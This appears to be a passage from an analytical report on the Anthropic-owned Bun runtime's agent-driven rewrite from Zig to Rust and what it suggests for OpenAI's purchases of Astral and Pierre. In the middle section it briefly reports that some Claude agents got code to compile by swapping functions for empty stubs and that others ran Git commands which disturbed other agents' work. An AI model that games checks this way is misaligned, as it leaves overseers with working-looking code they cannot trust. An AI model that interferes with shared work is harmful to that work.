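Bun's figures come from *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026), which used the project's public Git history. Anyone can also count Astral's releases and open issues on GitHub, but if the sale hasn't closed, Astral is still independent and the counts can't show how OpenAI treats its tools.

### Why Bun changed languages

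Bun's developers originally wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. JavaScript engines free memory automatically, and Bun has to combine the two approaches. In one bug, if a program reset a file compressor while Bun was still writing compressed data in the background, Bun used memory it had already freed and crashed.

Rust's compiler rejects most code that could make this mistake. Sumner had long wanted to prevent such bugs, but estimated that three engineers would need a year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines by hand. He decided to spend a week testing whether an unreleased Claude model could do it, though he did not expect the model to succeed.

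The port went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Bun's Zig code into Rust. Claude also worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. They tried the method on three files. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the fixes.
3. Up to 64 copies then worked through all 1,448 Zig files.
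4. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

Some agents ran Git commands that disturbed other agents' unfinished work, and some got code to compile by replacing functions with empty ones. Sumner changed their instructions and let them continue.

He merged the port on 14 May, 11 days after starting, once every test passed on every platform. The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The port added more than a million lines, so one person would have had to read over 90,000 lines a day to review it all in those 11 days. Pierre later used the change as one of its tests for CodeView.

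Bun kept its promise to work in the open by making the code and the translation guide public, so users could follow the work. But they had little say in whether it should happen, and Sumner didn't publish his full explanation until 8 July, almost eight weeks after the merge.

### The dispute over testing

The most prominent critic was Andrew Kelley, Zig's creator. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asked why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for "1 million lines of unreviewed slop".

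Two copies of Claude had checked every line, so the code was "unreviewed" only in the sense that people did not read most of it. Tests can show that the Rust version returns the same results as the Zig version, and the compiler can reject memory mistakes that the tests never triggered. Even so, Kelley was right that passing the tests did not prove the port correct. The developers found 19 faults that the port had introduced and said they had fixed them, according to the Russian news report *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026).

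The compiler's protection also has gaps. Rust lets programmers mark code as `unsafe` where the compiler cannot make all its usual checks, and about 4% of Bun's Rust code was marked this way in July. Piirainen, a long-time user, took this as a sign in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the port had failed to deliver the safety that justified it. Sumner's article gives a reasonable answer. Most of the marked blocks are a single line, often a call to one of the C or C++ libraries that Bun still uses, and the team planned to reduce their number.

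After the merge, Bun's team also ran 11 rounds of security review and began continuously fuzzing its parsers, which means feeding them unusual inputs to find crashes. Sumner wrote that the team had fuzzed other parts of the Zig version too. Kelley disputed this, saying Bun's developers had told the Zig team they were not fuzzing anything. Neither published records that would settle the disagreement.

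Neither Kelley nor Sumner was neutral. Bun used to donate $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation, and the payments stopped after Anthropic bought Bun, although Kelley said the foundation had expected that. Sumner works for Anthropic, whose model did the port. AkitaOnRails, an outside developer, defended the decision as serious and well executed in *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), and praised Sumner for describing the procedure in such detail.

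### One hundred days without a stable release

Bun released version 1.3.14 on 12 May and version 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, on 20 August. Before that, the most recent gap of more than a month between releases was in 2022 and lasted six weeks. Sumner had first announced version 1.4 for 7 July. Piirainen listed the later release dates that Bun also missed, and quoted a user who was switching to another language because of the delays.

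By July, Claude Code was already running on the Rust version of Bun, as was a public test service from the database company Prisma. Other users could install a preview, but those who needed a stable release had to stay on 1.3.14, so for them Bun did not "ship faster" that summer.

*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reported that version 1.4 fixed more than 2,900 issues and passed 1,517 more tests of compatibility with Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. On Linux, a minimal program started in 5.1 milliseconds instead of 10.9, and several web servers used 13% to 48% less memory under load.

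Jarred and colleagues attribute much of the savings in memory and processor time to changes in how Bun allocates and frees memory, rather than to Rust itself. Kelley had similarly argued in July that the team could have made many of the improvements without leaving Zig.

Releases then became regular again. On 10 October, Sumner (2026) announced 166 more fixes in *Bun v1.4.3* and a new tool that checks TypeScript code for type errors. In Bun's tests, the tool was three to six times as fast as the standard checker. It is useful to JavaScript developers generally, so Anthropic's ownership has not limited Bun to what Claude Code needs.

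Some users had to change their code to upgrade Bun. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's upgrade log, describes four things that broke. For example, one function no longer existed, and Bun enforced the format of its settings file more strictly. The developer fixed all four without redesigning anything.

Trigger.dev, a service for running background jobs, moved both its own code and its customers' code to Bun 1.4.4. According to *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026), that version included fixes from Bun's October security advisories. Version 1.3.14 appears to have remained the last release written in Zig. A company that distrusted the port could therefore keep the old code under the MIT licence, but would probably have to make the security fixes itself.

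### Thousands of pull requests from a bot

Even before the sale, a bot running Claude had more merged pull requests than any other contributor to Bun. Its share of the work then grew, and in the month before Piirainen wrote, it made about 15,800 commits, compared with Sumner's 790.

The bot also opened pull requests faster than the team could handle them. Lockwood counted 1,277 waiting on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. Lockwood estimated that testing them one at a time would take 86 days. Bun can test several at once, so it would take less time, but people would still have to decide which to accept. By mid-August, the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests from all contributors, compared with 441 for React.

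These figures make it likely that a person's small fix was harder to notice, though they don't measure how many outside contributors gave up or how long they waited for an answer. The code was "actively maintained" in that it changed constantly, but an outsider who wanted a maintainer's attention may have had a different impression.

### Astral's critics and the fork argument

Astral's users reacted before OpenAI had changed anything. In a Python forum thread titled *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, one member questioned whether Python should depend on tools from companies "that can just be bought". In another thread, a member offered to help fund and develop a fork.

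The Decoder's *OpenAI acquires Astral* reports that Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, argued that integration with Codex gave the tools the most room to grow. Integration does not remove the dependence on OpenAI, although the tools' permissive licences would allow a fork. In *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, Willison called the tools "increasingly load-bearing", meaning that more and more Python software relies on them. Commenters on a forum discussing the post doubted that a fork would find enough maintainers, and some preferred to wait.

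Another forum member suggested investing in pip, Python's older package installer. They found OpenAI's purchase less alarming because they thought much of uv's speed came from storing packages once and linking them into each project, which pip could also do.

### What this means for Pierre

Bun, Astral and Pierre differ in ways that affect how much their buyers have to lose:

| | Bun | Astral | Pierre |
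|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads around the time of the deal | 7.2 million a month | Hundreds of millions a month | About 8 million a month for Diffs, in June |
| Role in the buyer's product | Claude Code runs on it | OpenAI planned to connect the tools to Codex | The Codex app displays files and changes with Trees and Diffs |
| Open-source promise | MIT licence | Support after closing | Projects stay open source, with contributions from OpenAI |
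| Paid service | None | pyx, in development | Code Storage |

Bun and Diffs had similar download counts, but people run Bun directly, while Diffs is usually a small part of another product. Bun had more than 82,000 stars on GitHub, compared with fewer than 5,000 for Pierre's repository. A slow year for Diffs would attract less public criticism than Bun received, so the risk to OpenAI's reputation would be smaller.

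Bun is also more important to Anthropic than Pierre's tools are to OpenAI. Bun's developers wrote, "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." If Diffs broke, people could not review changes properly in the Codex app, but the agent could still write code. OpenAI still has enough reason to maintain Trees and Diffs. It may have less reason to maintain Highlights and Words, because there is no public evidence that Codex uses them.

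Anthropic has kept a similar promise about Bun for a year while depending on the code, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI will keep Pierre's libraries open source. But Anthropic's conduct is only indirect evidence about OpenAI, and a year is a short record for a company that plans to build on a library for five or ten years.

Bun's experience is more useful as a warning about what can change under the same licence. OpenAI could have agents rewrite Diffs, use the new version in Codex first and leave other companies with an old release for months. Pierre has already used an agent to improve the parser in CodeView. A rewrite of Diffs would be much smaller than Bun's, and each company could test it before upgrading. Even so, a 100-day gap between releases would be a drastic change for a library that released a new version every two or three days in early 2026.

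Astral should eventually provide more direct evidence, because OpenAI is buying it too and its team is also due to join Codex. If Astral's sale closes before Pierre's, Pierre's users could compare how often uv and Ruff release fixes, and how quickly the team answers outsiders, in the six months before and after Astral's closing date.
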